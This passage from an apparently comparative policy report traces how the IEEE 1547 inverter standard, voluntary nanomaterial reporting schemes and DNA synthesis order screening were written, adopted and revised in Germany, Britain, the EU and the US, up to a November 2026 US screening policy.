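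In early 2015 the manufacturer Enphase changed the settings of about 800,000 small inverters in Hawaii over the internet, reportedly in one day. This was much easier than in Germany because the inverters were already connected, unlike most of the German ones.

The repair in Germany also exposed a similar fault at low frequencies. Wind farms, biomass plants, small hydroelectric stations and combined heat and power plants were set to shut down if the frequency fell to 49.5 Hz, when the grid would already be short of power. A further study for the ministry put their capacity at 27 GW, nine times the reserve. A mass shutdown of solar panels at 50.2 Hz might even have pulled the frequency down to 49.5 Hz and triggered this second shutdown. In December 2014 the cabinet approved an amendment requiring the owners of about 21,000 plants to change their settings.

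Germany carried out the retrofit before the fault had caused a blackout, which was possible only because someone noticed the problem in time. The retrofit cost little compared with the power stations it protected. Collingridge's warning about technologies that become hard to change applies only partly here, because the panels and wiring could stay and mostly only the settings had to change.

### The American rewrite

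The US standard had the same flaw, but the country had less solar power to expose it. The IEEE reaffirmed the 2003 standard unchanged in 2008. In 2014 it issued an amendment that allowed, but did not require, inverters to stay connected through a disturbance and help control voltage. Boemer and colleagues call this step "relatively late". Work on a full revision began the same year.

Crews on local lines preferred generators to stop during a fault. Transmission grid operators needed them to stay connected, which is known as ride-through, because a fault on one high-voltage line can disturb the voltage across a whole region. EPRI Journal's *How a Revised National Standard for Distributed Energy Resources Could Change* quotes Andrew Levitt of PJM, the grid operator for 13 mid-Atlantic and midwestern states, who feared that by 2021 a single disturbance might switch off 1,000 megawatts of small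 generators in New Jersey.

Opponents replied that small generators had never tripped on a wide scale in the United States, and that ride-through would make islanding more likely. EPRI's best evidence against the first point came from larger plants. In August 2016, during the Blue Cut wildfire in California, faults on a high-voltage line caused several large solar farms to shut down, and the grid lost 1,200 megawatts. A month later, the sudden loss of several wind farms in a storm triggered a blackout across South Australia. Neither case involved rooftop systems, and the California solar farms were connected to the transmission grid, which IEEE 1547 does not cover. But both cases showed that inverters could fail together when they shared a wrong setting. A later analysis, which EPRI treats as suggestive, found signs that many small systems had stopped supplying power in California in 2018.

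The new edition came out in April 2018 and reversed most of the old instructions. A small generator that once had 0.16 seconds to stop must now keep running for about five minutes at any frequency between 57.0 and 61.8 Hz. Inverters must also be able to regulate voltage and communicate with the grid operator.

The standard also requires the gradual response to high frequency that Germany adopted. In the draft that Boemer and colleagues describe, output by default starts to fall at 60.036 Hz and would reach zero after a further rise of 3 Hz. At 60.5 Hz, an inverter running at full power therefore cuts its output by about 15%, where an older inverter would have cut all of it. In June 2018 the IEEE published a correction because the formula for this response had a plus or minus sign reversed, according to IEEE's page on the standard.

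The committee created three categories for low voltage. Category I is mild enough for almost any generator, including engines that burn landfill gas, which a stricter rule might have kept off the grid. Category III is the most demanding and is intended for places with a lot of solar power. It requires an inverter to keep supplying power for at least ten seconds while the voltage is between 50% and 70% of normal. At lower voltages, the inverter uses momentary cessation, which means it stays connected but briefly stops feeding in current, then resumes quickly when the voltage recovers. EPRI presents this compromise as a way to ease the disagreement between local crews and transmission operators.

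Each state has to choose the categories and many of the settings. The Interstate Renewable Energy Council (IREC), a non-profit group that helps states write connection rules, publishes a list of more than fifty decisions they have to make. EPRI expected discussions in each state to take one to two years. OSI's committees also left options for users to settle, which took years. Some of the states' choices affect what owners earn, since an inverter that helps hold the voltage down may have to generate less. *Making the Grid Smarter*, a summary of IREC's advice by the US national laboratory NLR, recommends that regulators track these losses and consider compensation.

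### Five years without a certified inverter

In 2020, two years after the standard, the IEEE published new procedures for testing whether equipment meets it. The UL certification standard that uses them followed in September 2020, but manufacturers found inconsistencies and UL issued another edition in September 2021. The IEEE warned that any state requiring compliant inverters before April 2023 might block people from connecting to the grid, because there might be no certified model to buy.

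Predictions of when the inverters would arrive kept slipping. EPRI Journal expected them by 2021, and in 2019 IREC gave 2022 as the date. *Nearly all smart inverter manufacturers will be delivering smart inverters* (pv magazine USA, August 2022) reported that IREC now expected most manufacturers to deliver them between March and August 2023. Maryland, Massachusetts, New York and Washington, D.C., had tied their requirements to the inverters' arrival. California and Hawaii, which had more rooftop solar, had written their own rules without waiting, and manufacturers were already meeting them.

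In the same article the chair of the SunSpec Alliance, an industry group, predicted that more than 30 states would set requirements by April 2023. In June 2024 IREC's tracker listed seven: California, Maryland, Massachusetts, Minnesota, New Mexico, Oregon and Pennsylvania (Nadeau, 2024, *Adoption of IEEE 1547-2018 smart inverter standard growing in U.S*). IREC counts a state only when it has set a date from which new applications must use certified inverters. Ohio adopted the standard on 5 November 2025, which makes at least eight (*Tracker Report January 2026*, 2026).

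Only eight of the fifty states have adopted the standard, which is a poor result, but its reach is wider than that suggests. Those eight have about a quarter of the country's people, and California alone has roughly a third of the country's small-scale solar capacity. Some utilities and regional grid operators, including PJM, have also adopted the standard without waiting for a state to act.

IREC and the campaign group Vote Solar grade the rules for connecting small generators in the 50 states, Washington, D.C., and Puerto Rico. A reference to IEEE 1547 is one of more than fifty good practices they count. Freeing the Grid's *Introduction to Interconnection Grades* (May 2026) gives New Mexico the only A and 43 of the 52 jurisdictions a C or worse. Thirteen of those received an F, which means that they have no statewide rules and leave each utility to write its own. Utility Dive names Georgia,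 Tennessee and Missouri among them. New Mexico earned credit for including IEEE 1547, but some of its screening tests for new projects did not match the standard.

### Who wrote the rules

Utilities had a motive to limit what small generators could do. A rooftop system reduces a utility's sales, and one that can control voltage may replace equipment the utility would otherwise have built and charged for. John Farrell, host of the Institute for Local Self-Reliance's 2026 podcast *States Can Stop Utilities From Strangling Local Solar*, argues that utilities have a conflict of interest because they manage the connection of generators that compete with their own. The institute campaigns for locally owned energy, but the conflict he describes is clear enough.

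Several facts weigh against the view that utilities wrote the 2003 limits to hold solar back. Richard DeBlasio, who chaired the committee, worked at the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, a federal laboratory that had good reason to want solar to spread. A single national standard also helped manufacturers, who would otherwise have had to meet different requirements for each utility. Germany had a similar rule while it was subsidising solar panels more generously than almost any other country. When the rule became dangerous, the companies that run the grid were among the first to suffer from it, which would be surprising if it had been written in their favour.

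A narrower explanation fits better. The people who best understood the subject worked on local distribution lines, and they mainly feared a wire staying live when it should have been dead. They wrote a good rule for that problem. Transmission operators, whose problem would come later, had little reason to care about a few thousand rooftops in 2003.

The 2018 revision involved a wider mix of people. More than 100 experts worked on it for four years, and EPRI staff led the groups on voltage control, ride-through and communication. EPRI says it lobbies for no one, although its money comes mainly from utilities. The officers included people from a utility, an inverter maker and the National Renewable Energy Laboratory. IREC, which wants more small generators connected, also took part. The drafters had to resolve over 1,500 ballot comments. The record shows that local and transmission operators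 disagreed, and momentary cessation was the compromise. No clause obviously favours one side.

### Written early, revised late

The 2003 limits were reasonable when they were written. If nobody had written a standard until solar was common, every utility would have set its own terms, as utilities still do in thirteen American jurisdictions. David Golembeski of IREC says in the podcast that these places tend to have little solar and that states often write connection rules only once there is a problem. An inverter installed before then may run for ten years or more on its original settings.

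By a rough estimate, the rule went out of date in about 2008, when the likely loss of solar power in a simultaneous shutdown passed the known reserve of 3 GW. Germany had about 3 GW of solar panels at the end of 2006, 6 GW at the end of 2008 and 18 GW at the end of 2010, but the panels never all run at full power together. Engineers changed the rule for new systems in 2011. Two-thirds of the capacity in place at the end of 2010 had been installed in the previous two years, so a revision in 2008 would have avoided much of the retrofit.

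The American delay was longer, and drafting accounted for only a small part of it. Eleven years passed between the first edition and the 2014 amendment. The rewrite came four years later, and certified inverters five years after that. Regulators in California and Hawaii moved faster when they had a reason to.

So most of the blame belongs to late revision, but the original standard could have made revision easier. It relied on solar being rare but set no limit based on that assumption. A sentence requiring a review once small generators could together exceed some share of the grid's reserve would have been easy to add in 2003, and anyone with installation statistics could have checked it each year. The IEEE's ten-year limit gives some protection against neglect, but a fixed deadline does not adjust to a market that may triple in two years.

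The 2018 edition expires in 2028, according to the IEEE (2026) list of the 1547 series. Working groups on the standard and its test procedures are active (Ropp, 2026, *Grid Interconnection Standards for Energy Storage*). IEEE members were still voting on corrections to those test procedures in June 2026 (Poplawski, Slay and Kolln, 2026, *Energy Storage Reliability Standards Activities*). For many states that have not yet adopted the 2018 edition, its successor may come out first.

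## Nanomaterials: voluntary reporting and ISO definitions

Anyone with installation statistics could have seen that IEEE 1547 was going out of date, but governments had no comparable data on nanomaterials in the mid-2000s. Britain and the United States did not know which companies made these materials, in what amounts, or whether they were dangerous, so they asked companies to report this voluntarily, and few did.

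A nanomaterial consists of particles, fibres or other structures between about 1 and 100 nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre) across. Smoke contains particles this small, so regulators call nanomaterials that people make on purpose "engineered". Some of these are old, such as carbon black, a fine soot that tyre makers have used to strengthen rubber since 1915. Others, such as carbon nanotubes, were just reaching the market when the voluntary rules were written. Because many of the products were already on sale, the rules were early mainly in relation to knowledge of the hazard.

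### Why size might matter

Grinding a substance into smaller pieces gives it more surface, and chemical reactions take place at surfaces. *Considerations on a Definition of Nanomaterial for Regulatory Purposes* (Lövestam, Rauscher and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of ten grams of silver, which has a surface of about 5 square centimetres as a single ball but almost 600 square metres, about 1.2 million times as much, as particles 10 nm wide. Particles this small may also pass through barriers in the lung, gut or brain that stop larger ones.

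These were reasons to expect harm, but Lövestam and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre wrote that there was still "limited evidence of actual harm". Toxicologists usually measure a dose by weight, which may be the wrong measure if the effect depends on surface area. Laboratories also had no agreed way to measure the particles.

American law also left a gap. A company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before making a new chemical, but the agency treated two forms of a substance with the same molecular identity as one chemical, so a company could start making a nanoscale version of an existing chemical without notifying it. The EPA did treat carbon nanotubes as new, and it had reviewed more than fifty notices for nanotubes and other new nanoscale chemicals since January 2005. For nanoscale versions of existing chemicals, it relied on companies to report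 voluntarily.

### ISO's vocabulary and workplace guidance

ISO set up technical committee 229, on nanotechnologies, in 2005. *Nanotechnologies* (2023), which contains ISO's current definitions, defines a nanomaterial as any material with at least one external dimension in the nanoscale, approximately 1 to 100 nm, or with internal or surface structure at that scale. The committee acknowledges in the same document that biological effects involve structures outside that range. It calls its definition of the nanoscale "a general descriptor" to help people communicate, and the definition was never a safety limit.

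The 2023 text replaced four technical specifications, the oldest from 2011. The committee has also published workplace guidance, including a 2008 report on safe practice and a 2014 specification for "control banding", a method for employers who lack toxicity data. The employer sorts a material by its likely hazard and by how easily it gets into the air, then looks up the matching precaution, from ordinary ventilation to a sealed enclosure. NIH matched experiments to laboratories in a similar way in 1976. NIH could withdraw a grant for noncompliance, but employers who ignore ISO's guidance don't have to report it, so its adoption is hard to judge.

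### The DuPont framework

DuPont, the American chemical company, and Environmental Defense, a campaign group later renamed Environmental Defense Fund, set out to help companies make decisions without good data. They began working together in 2005 and published their Nano Risk Framework in June 2007. Goode (2007), in *Framing the DuPont/ED Nano Risk Framework*, describes its six steps. A company:

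1. describes the material and its intended uses;
2. profiles its properties, hazards and exposures from manufacture to disposal;
3. evaluates the risks;
4. assesses ways to manage them;
5. decides whether to continue, and records why;
6. reviews the decision regularly.

When data are missing, the company must assume a reasonable worst case. It also needs more information as a material moves from the laboratory towards the market.

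A year later, Environmental Defense Fund (2008) reported more than 3,000 downloads of the framework from nearly 100 countries. DuPont had made it mandatory for its nanotechnology work, General Electric had recommended it, and the start-up Nanostellar was using it on its catalysts. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, had encouraged insurers to ask whether their clients followed it. Downloads are even weaker evidence of adoption than endorsements, and of the companies named in the announcement, only DuPont and Nanostellar were clearly using the framework.

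A coalition of 20 unions and campaign groups had rejected the draft in April 2007. Its members included Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and the United Steelworkers, according to Gale, in *Labor/environmental coalition rejects nanotechnology treatise*. Their open letter, published by ETC Group, argued that voluntary rules had often delayed or weakened binding ones. They had refused to help draft the framework in case their involvement made it look legitimate. Goode also reports complaints that the framework suited large corporations better than small developers and might weaken the case for compulsory rules.

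The worst-case assumption is evidence against the idea that DuPont wrote the framework to set itself lenient requirements. DuPont's partner also later campaigned for compulsory reporting, which would be odd if the framework had been meant to prevent it. The coalition was closer to right about delay, but governments' own voluntary schemes caused most of it.

### Eleven submissions in Britain

In March 2006 Britain's environment ministry, Defra, consulted on a voluntary reporting scheme. It received 37 replies, 15 of them from industry (Defra, 2006). Some respondents wanted the scheme to be compulsory from the start, but the ministry answered that it did not have enough evidence of risk to justify compulsion. The scheme was meant to collect that evidence, so if companies did not report, the ministry would have no better grounds for compelling them than before.

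The scheme ran for two years from September 2006. Defra invited manufacturers, importers, users, universities and waste handlers to report "free" engineered nanomaterials, meaning those not fixed in a solid. The scheme covered any quantity of material with two or more dimensions of up to 200 nm, twice ISO's upper limit, because novel effects can occur above 100 nm. The form was long, but participants could leave parts of it blank, and Defra would not ask anyone for new animal tests. It promised to keep commercial data confidential and to publish only general quarterly updates.

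Defra had received six submissions to the UK's voluntary reporting scheme by April 2007 (Bergeson, *Few Submissions Made Under UK's Voluntary Reporting Scheme*, 2007). It had nine by October and still nine the following May. By the seventh quarterly update it had eleven, nine from industry and two from academia (CSEP Library, *Voluntary Reporting Schemes and Nanotechnology*, 2009). An advisory committee had recommended clearer guidance in mid-2007, but this made little difference. Nobody knew how many British organisations handled nanomaterials, so we can't tell what share the eleven represent.

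### The American scheme

The EPA tried harder to collect the information it lacked. It launched the Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program in January 2008, after two and a half years of meetings and consultations. Companies in the basic part would submit what they already knew about each material's properties, hazards, uses and safety precautions, while those in the in-depth part would work with the agency on new tests. EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program* (2008) set a six-month target for the basic part because commenters had warned that participants in voluntary schemes tend to wait until the end. Staff contacted more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations.

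To estimate the gap, the agency compared the submissions with two public lists. One was a catalogue of nanomaterials for sale by a company called Nanowerk, and the other was a Wilson Center inventory of consumer products whose makers appeared to claim nanoscale ingredients. EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009) gives these results:

| Measure | Count |
|---|---|
| Companies and associations that had submitted by 8 December 2008 | 29 |
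| Nanoscale materials they reported | 123 |
| Companies that agreed to take part in testing | 4 |
| Existing chemicals probably on sale in nanoscale form | 91 |
| Of those 91, chemicals that appeared in submissions by 1 September | 28 |
| Of those 28, chemicals reported as being in commercial production | 15 |

The EPA counted each size and shape of a chemical as a separate material, and on that basis concluded that companies had not reported about 90% of the materials likely to be on sale. This figure is rough because the lists behind it included foreign suppliers that might never have sold in the United States, which would exaggerate the gap, but also missed products whose makers did not advertise their nanoscale ingredients.

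Few submissions included studies of toxicity or of what happens to the material in the environment. Many companies claimed that some of their information was confidential, which limited what the agency could publish. The agency concluded that "most companies are not inclined to voluntarily test their nanoscale materials".

Even so, the agency judged the programme successful so far. In under a year it had obtained data it would not otherwise have had, and had found several companies that should already have filed legal notices for nanotubes or similar materials. Environmental Defense Fund's *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data* (2009) judges the same results a failure. It puts coverage at less than 10% of more than 1,000 materials and says the agency "squandered precious time". The group was not neutral, since its scientist Richard Denison had sat on the committee that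 advised the EPA in 2005 to start work on compulsory measures alongside the voluntary programme.

The EPA compared the programme with having no information, while the Environmental Defense Fund compared it with a legal requirement to report. Before the programme began, the advisory committee had proposed measures of success, the first of which was the participation rate. The programme was failing by that measure, and the EPA itself listed higher participation among the things it still needed.

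### Why companies held back

British companies told Defra that they were unsure what the scheme covered, had few resources and worried about confidentiality. American commenters said the full form would burden small businesses unfamiliar with chemicals law. Both governments had tried to meet these objections by making most of the form optional and protecting trade secrets, which suggests that the objections only partly explain the low participation.

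Reporting also drew attention to a company. The EPA published the participants' names, except for two whose identities it kept confidential. Taking part could lead to legal obligations, as it did for the companies that had neglected to file notices. Companies had a further reason to avoid testing, because American law already required manufacturers to tell the EPA if they learned that a chemical posed a substantial risk.

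In return, the EPA offered participants feedback on their data. It also said it would consider how companies responded when deciding whether to use its legal powers, but this was a weak threat because any resulting rule would apply to companies whether or not they had reported. The EPA also could not distinguish companies that withheld information from those with nothing to report, and voluntary disclosure by AI companies has the same problem.

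### Compulsory reporting

The EPA said in January 2009 that it would consider using its legal powers to collect the missing data. It issued a rule to do so in January 2017, nine years after the voluntary programme began. According to InterNano, the rule requires manufacturers, importers and processors to report once on each existing nanoscale chemical they handle, giving its identity, production volume, method of manufacture, uses and releases, along with any health and safety data they already have. The EPA had asked for similar information in 2008, so the voluntary programme in effect served as a draft of the rule. Like the basic programme, the rule does not require new tests.

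France moved faster and passed a law in 2010. Since 2013, anyone who makes, imports or distributes at least 100 grams a year of a substance in nanoparticle form has had to declare it annually or risk a fine. In the first year, more than 900 organisations filed over 3,000 declarations. The comparison with Britain's eleven submissions is not exact, because the French register covers distributors and old products such as carbon black, but those differences can't explain most of the gap.

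Denmark and Belgium also set up registers. An assessment apparently of the Belgian register, reproduced on the contracts site Law Insider, counts 540 registrations for 2018, of which 100 were complete, 424 limited and 16 simplified. Mandatory registration brought companies in, but on those figures most of them did not provide full information.

The European Union had the same legal gap as the United States, because a company could register a chemical under REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, without saying much about its nanoscale forms. The EU amended the law's annexes in 2018, and since January 2020 companies have had to describe those forms and provide safety information about them. In late 2020 the European Chemicals Agency estimated that about 300 substances on the market probably existed in nanoscale forms. Britain, which had run the first voluntary scheme, did not create its own register.

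### Whose definition became law

ISO's definition was too loose for a compulsory rule, which must be precise enough for a court to apply. Most powders contain particles of many sizes, and the definition does not specify how many must be small. Lövestam and colleagues concluded in 2010 that no internationally agreed definition was fit for legislation, and recommended one that covered only particles and was based on size alone.

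The European Commission adopted this advice in its *Commission Recommendation of 18 October 2011 on the definition of nanomaterial*. A material qualifies if at least half of its particles, by number, measure between 1 and 100 nm in one or more dimensions. A powder with sixty particles 50 nm wide for every forty that are 500 nm wide therefore counts as a nanomaterial, although the small particles make up less than 0.2% of its weight.

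The Commission quoted ISO's definition in its preamble but dropped ISO's second category, materials with internal or surface structure at the nanoscale. It kept the range of 1 to 100 nm without ISO's "approximately", although its scientific advisers had said that the upper limit was a matter of general consensus and had no scientific evidence behind it. The French register also uses the 50% rule. The American rule has a similar size range but also requires the material to have unusual properties because of its size. ISO's committee therefore helped settle the vocabulary, but governments wrote the parts that determine who has to report.

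The choice of 50% deserves some suspicion. The Commission's advisers had suggested a threshold of 0.15%, but the Commission said this would cover too many common materials. The higher threshold suited manufacturers of pigments and fillers. This does not prove regulatory capture, because the published text does not record who asked for the higher figure. ISO's definition, written by a committee open to industry experts, is broader, but it cost industry nothing because it imposed no obligations.

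The EU also published its definition before anyone had a validated method for counting particles in this way, and laboratories could classify identical materials differently (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025, *Aiming for AI Interoperability*). To fix this, an EU project called NanoDefine, with 29 partners in 11 countries, evaluated more than 40 techniques and wrote 23 standard procedures. Faveri and colleagues consider the project a success and conclude that definitions and measurement methods should be developed together and early.

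The Commission had promised to review the definition by December 2014 but did not publish the new version until June 2022, more than seven years later. The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 10 June 2022 on the definition of nanomaterial* (2022) said that core terms should follow ISO's where applicable, but it still left out materials with only internal or surface structure and newly excluded liquid droplets. France's health and safety agency, ANSES (2023), called the new version too restrictive and urged a broader one. According to the Joint Research Centre (2025), REACH still used the 2011 definition.

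### Did the silence do any harm?

Companies that did not report could argue that later evidence supports their decision. Two decades after regulators began to worry, doctors have not traced any widespread disease to engineered nanomaterials. Factories had also already handled the materials sold in the greatest volume, such as carbon black and silica, for decades. If the danger was small, low reporting did little harm, and a compulsory register in 2006 would have produced mostly paperwork.

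The laboratory evidence is more worrying. In 2014 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified one type of multi-walled carbon nanotube as possibly carcinogenic to humans, based mainly on animal experiments. In 2022 the EU banned titanium dioxide, which contains some nanoscale particles, as a food colouring because its food safety agency could not rule out DNA damage. Both decisions relied on published research. The voluntary schemes collected few toxicity studies and would have added little to that research even with more participants.

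A register is more useful for finding out who has been exposed. Exposure is increasing because a growing number of consumer products contain nanomaterials, according to *The Use of Metal and Non-metal Nanomaterials in Consumer Products* (2024), a report published by the British government. The lack of known cases is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because doctors would struggle to link an illness to a material if nobody had recorded where it was used. Mesothelioma, the cancer that asbestos causes, usually appears thirty years or more after exposure. If long, stiff nanotubes caused something similar, the first cases among workers exposed in 2006 would be unlikely before the late 2030s, and investigators in Britain would have little more than eleven submissions to show where those people had worked.

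## DNA synthesis: screening orders for dangerous sequences

DNA makers were more willing to help governments than nanomaterial companies, which mostly ignored requests for information. Some DNA makers began checking orders for dangerous genes in the early 2000s, and several of the largest agreed on a common protocol in 2009, nearly a year before the US government issued its own guidance. By 2026 some companies were asking Congress to make the checks compulsory.

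DNA synthesis companies make DNA to order. A biologist sends a sequence of the letters A, C, G and T, each standing for one building block, or nucleotide, and the company assembles the molecule and ships it. Short pieces can arrive within 24 hours in many parts of the world and a gene in about a week, according to *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025), a report from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC). Officials call the business nucleic acid synthesis because it also makes RNA.

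In 2002 three scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook announced that they had made infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA, without starting from live virus. One of them, Eckard Wimmer, said they meant it as a warning that terrorists could do the same. Other scientists doubted that many people could. Turning ordered DNA into a working virus takes laboratory skills that are hard to learn from a written protocol, and there are other ways to get a pathogen. Screening was therefore a precaution against something that few people could do but more might learn to do.

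### What a supplier checks

Suppliers that screen orders check both the sequence and the customer. Software compares the sequence with databases of known genomes, and if the closest match is a regulated pathogen or toxin, a specialist reviews the order. Officials call such a sequence a "sequence of concern". The supplier also confirms the customer's name, institution and contact details, and checks the name against government lists. Anyone ordering a sequence of concern has to show a legitimate use for it.

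The sequence check and the customer check depend on each other. Vaccine researchers have good reasons to order pathogen genes, so a sequence match alone does not justify refusing an order. A customer's respectable address is weak evidence that an order is safe unless the supplier knows what it is sending.

### The companies write the first rules

*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces DNA order screening to Blue Heron Biotech, an American company founded in 1999. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Blue Heron tested a program called Blackwatch, which compared orders with the genomes of "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that US law controls most strictly. The company kept the database on its own computers, so customers' designs remained secret.

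Two events gave other companies reason to follow. In 2004 Congress made it a crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without authorisation, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. The law's definition of the virus arguably included the harmless relative used as a vaccine, and DNA makers worried that they might commit a serious felony by filling an ordinary order. In June 2006 *The Guardian* reported that a journalist, using an invented company name, had bought a harmless 78-letter piece of the smallpox genome and had it delivered to a house in London.

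That summer seven companies formed a consortium to harmonise their checks and lobby for rules they considered sensible. They agreed with the FBI on how to report suspicious orders, but the group relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

In 2009 DNA synthesis companies disagreed about how thoroughly to screen orders. A group of German firms had drafted a code that required human experts to review every worrying match. Two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed an automatic comparison with a fixed list, which would be faster and cheaper but miss more. *Nature* called the dispute a "standards war". Critics said the cheaper method was weaker than what many firms already did, and its backers withdrew it by September. In November GeneArt, DNA2.0, Blue Heron and two others founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). Its protocol resembled the German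 code, with human review of matches and a duty to keep records for eight years, although no government yet required this.

### Guidance that took thirteen years to update

In December 2006 a federal advisory board recommended compulsory common screening standards and suggested requiring federally funded scientists to buy only from suppliers that met them. Officials chose voluntary guidance instead, partly because they could update it more easily than a law.

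The Department of Health and Human Services issued the guidance in October 2010. It covered only double-stranded DNA and asked suppliers to detect dangerous stretches as short as 200 letters, a length the department conceded was arbitrary. Some people in the industry thought the guidance asked for less than companies were already doing.

The department had promised to review its guidance regularly, but a review in 2018 stalled, another began in 2020, and the new version appeared only in October 2023. In the meantime, Canadian scientists had made horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA, which specialists had considered infeasible for a virus of that type. The consortium revised its own protocol in 2017, 2020 and 2024. The guidance was easier to change than a law, but the department had no deadline for changing it.

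ISO published ISO 20688-2 in 2024. The standard mainly concerns the quality of manufactured genes, but it also requires screening. NIST, which led the American group on the ISO committee, supported the work.

| | US guidance, 2010 | US guidance, 2023 | ISO 20688-2, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Double-stranded DNA | DNA and RNA, single- or double-stranded | Double-stranded DNA |
| Shortest stretch to detect | 200 letters | 50 letters | 50 letters |
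| What counts as dangerous | Sequences from regulated pathogens and toxins | Also sequences from other organisms that could threaten health, farming or the environment | Sequences with harmful functions, or that increase toxicity or the ability to cause disease |
| Who should act | DNA suppliers | Suppliers, resellers, users and makers of synthesis machines | DNA suppliers |

The ISO standard was narrower than the American guidance issued a year earlier. Its main advantage is international recognition. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) argue in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that a supplier could use one certificate in several countries if national rules referred to the standard.

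### Who screens, and who pays

The consortium represents "a majority of the global synthesis market", according to *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). Its members include large Chinese suppliers such as BGI, although China has no national rule on screening. This is unusually high adoption for a voluntary standard. Britain's nanomaterials scheme, by comparison, received only eleven submissions.

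Market share is a misleading measure of screening coverage, because if companies with 90% of sales refuse a dangerous order, the buyer can still go to the others. The number of suppliers that would fill the order is what matters, and Mehta and Hopkins write that smaller suppliers were still inconsistent about screening in 2024. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) gives two targets set by Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on DNA security: more than 80% of companies screening both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% of suppliers recognising dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

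Cost is the main reason companies stay out of voluntary screening. Software can compare sequences cheaply, and two non-profit projects, SecureDNA and IBBIS, offer theirs for free. But companies must also pay specialists to investigate matches, many of which are false alarms, and this is the expensive part. The price of DNA has fallen steadily while that work has not become much cheaper, so screening takes up a growing share of the cost of an order. A company that skips screening can charge less or deliver sooner, while the benefit of its rivals' screening goes to the public. By contrast, an office that paid to install the networking standard TCP/IP got something useful for its money.

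Jason Gammack, who runs the DNA maker Ansa Biotechnologies, makes the industry's case against leaving screening voluntary in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Companies that screen have some private reasons to do so. A disaster traced to ordered DNA could ruin the market for all of them, and a record of careful checks would help a company defend itself in court.

### Two tests of the system

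In May 2024 Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, and two colleagues reported that they had placed disguised orders with 38 suppliers for DNA that a skilled person could have used to rebuild the 1918 influenza virus, a select agent. Thirty-six of the companies, including twelve members of the consortium, were willing to supply the DNA.

The consortium called the study misleading, saying that the companies knew the orders came from prominent MIT laboratories and that its members had screened both sequence and customer correctly. This is a reasonable objection to the test of customer checks, since suppliers should trust a well-known influenza or biosecurity laboratory. But most of the companies tested were not members, so the consortium could not answer for them. Esvelt also founded SecureDNA, so he had his own screening system to promote, although it was free. The test seems to have shown how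 little the sequence check alone would stop, but not that a stranger could have bought the same material.

In October 2025 *Science* published a study of whether artificial intelligence could get past the screening software. Researchers from Microsoft, the DNA makers Twist Bioscience and IDT, IBBIS and several companies that work on screening used AI protein-design tools to produce dangerous sequences, then checked whether screening programs would flag them. Some programs missed them. The team helped develop a patch, and in a second test the patched programs flagged all but 3% of the malicious orders.

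The patch is good evidence that developers can repair the software once someone finds a weakness. But it protects only the suppliers that install it, and only against the kind of design the team tried. Existing screening relies heavily on resemblance to known pathogens. AI design makes this approach less reliable, because a new sequence can do the same harm while looking less like anything in the database. NIST has been developing tests based on what a sequence does, which should stay useful for longer. EBRC found in 2025 that suppliers had no way to measure how well their own systems worked.

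By November 2026, Monrad and colleagues were warning that new laboratory methods and AI agents might have made many current screening protocols inadequate without further patches. They added that they would drop the approach if it stopped working, which is unusual for a funder to say about its main project.

### Screening becomes a condition of federal money

The first attempt to give the guidance legal force came in President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, which told federal agencies to make screening a condition of research grants. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the rules in April 2024 as the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* and revised them that September. From 26 April 2025, federally funded researchers were to buy only from suppliers that followed the framework. The NIH Guidelines of 1976 had also made compliance a condition of grants.

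Suppliers attested to their own compliance by signing a public statement, which they renewed every year. They had three days to tell customers if they stopped complying. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security kept a list of the companies that had signed. The 2023 order had also required NIST to write technical specifications and the Department of Homeland Security to develop stress tests, but neither had finished when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

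On 5 May 2025, nine days after the framework was due to take effect, Trump ordered its replacement within 90 days. He also asked for a plan by November for screening outside federally funded research. Both deadlines passed. Before the replacement appeared, Epstein and colleagues found that researchers were unsure whether the 2023 guidance still applied, because the framework had superseded it without explicitly cancelling it.

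### The policy of November 2026

The White House issued the new policy, known as NSTM-6, on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group that has long campaigned for screening, describes it in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone receiving federal money for life-science research, directly or through another grantee, must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and synthesis machines from certified "Adherent Suppliers". To qualify, a supplier must:

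- run every order of 50 nucleotides or more through a screening system that NIST has verified;
- verify its customers;
- report flagged orders;
- keep records for at least eight years.

The biggest change is that someone other than the supplier will judge whether the screening works. NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences, and test screening systems and suppliers by trying to get past them. Verified screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI.

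The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which print DNA in the customer's own laboratory. A new machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that this rule does not cover the many machines already in use. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, reports that the policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy old machines back but does not require them to.

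A grantee that breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The government can also sue under the False Claims Act, its main law against fraud by those it pays. These penalties are heavier than the three-year restriction NIH imposed on Martin Cline.

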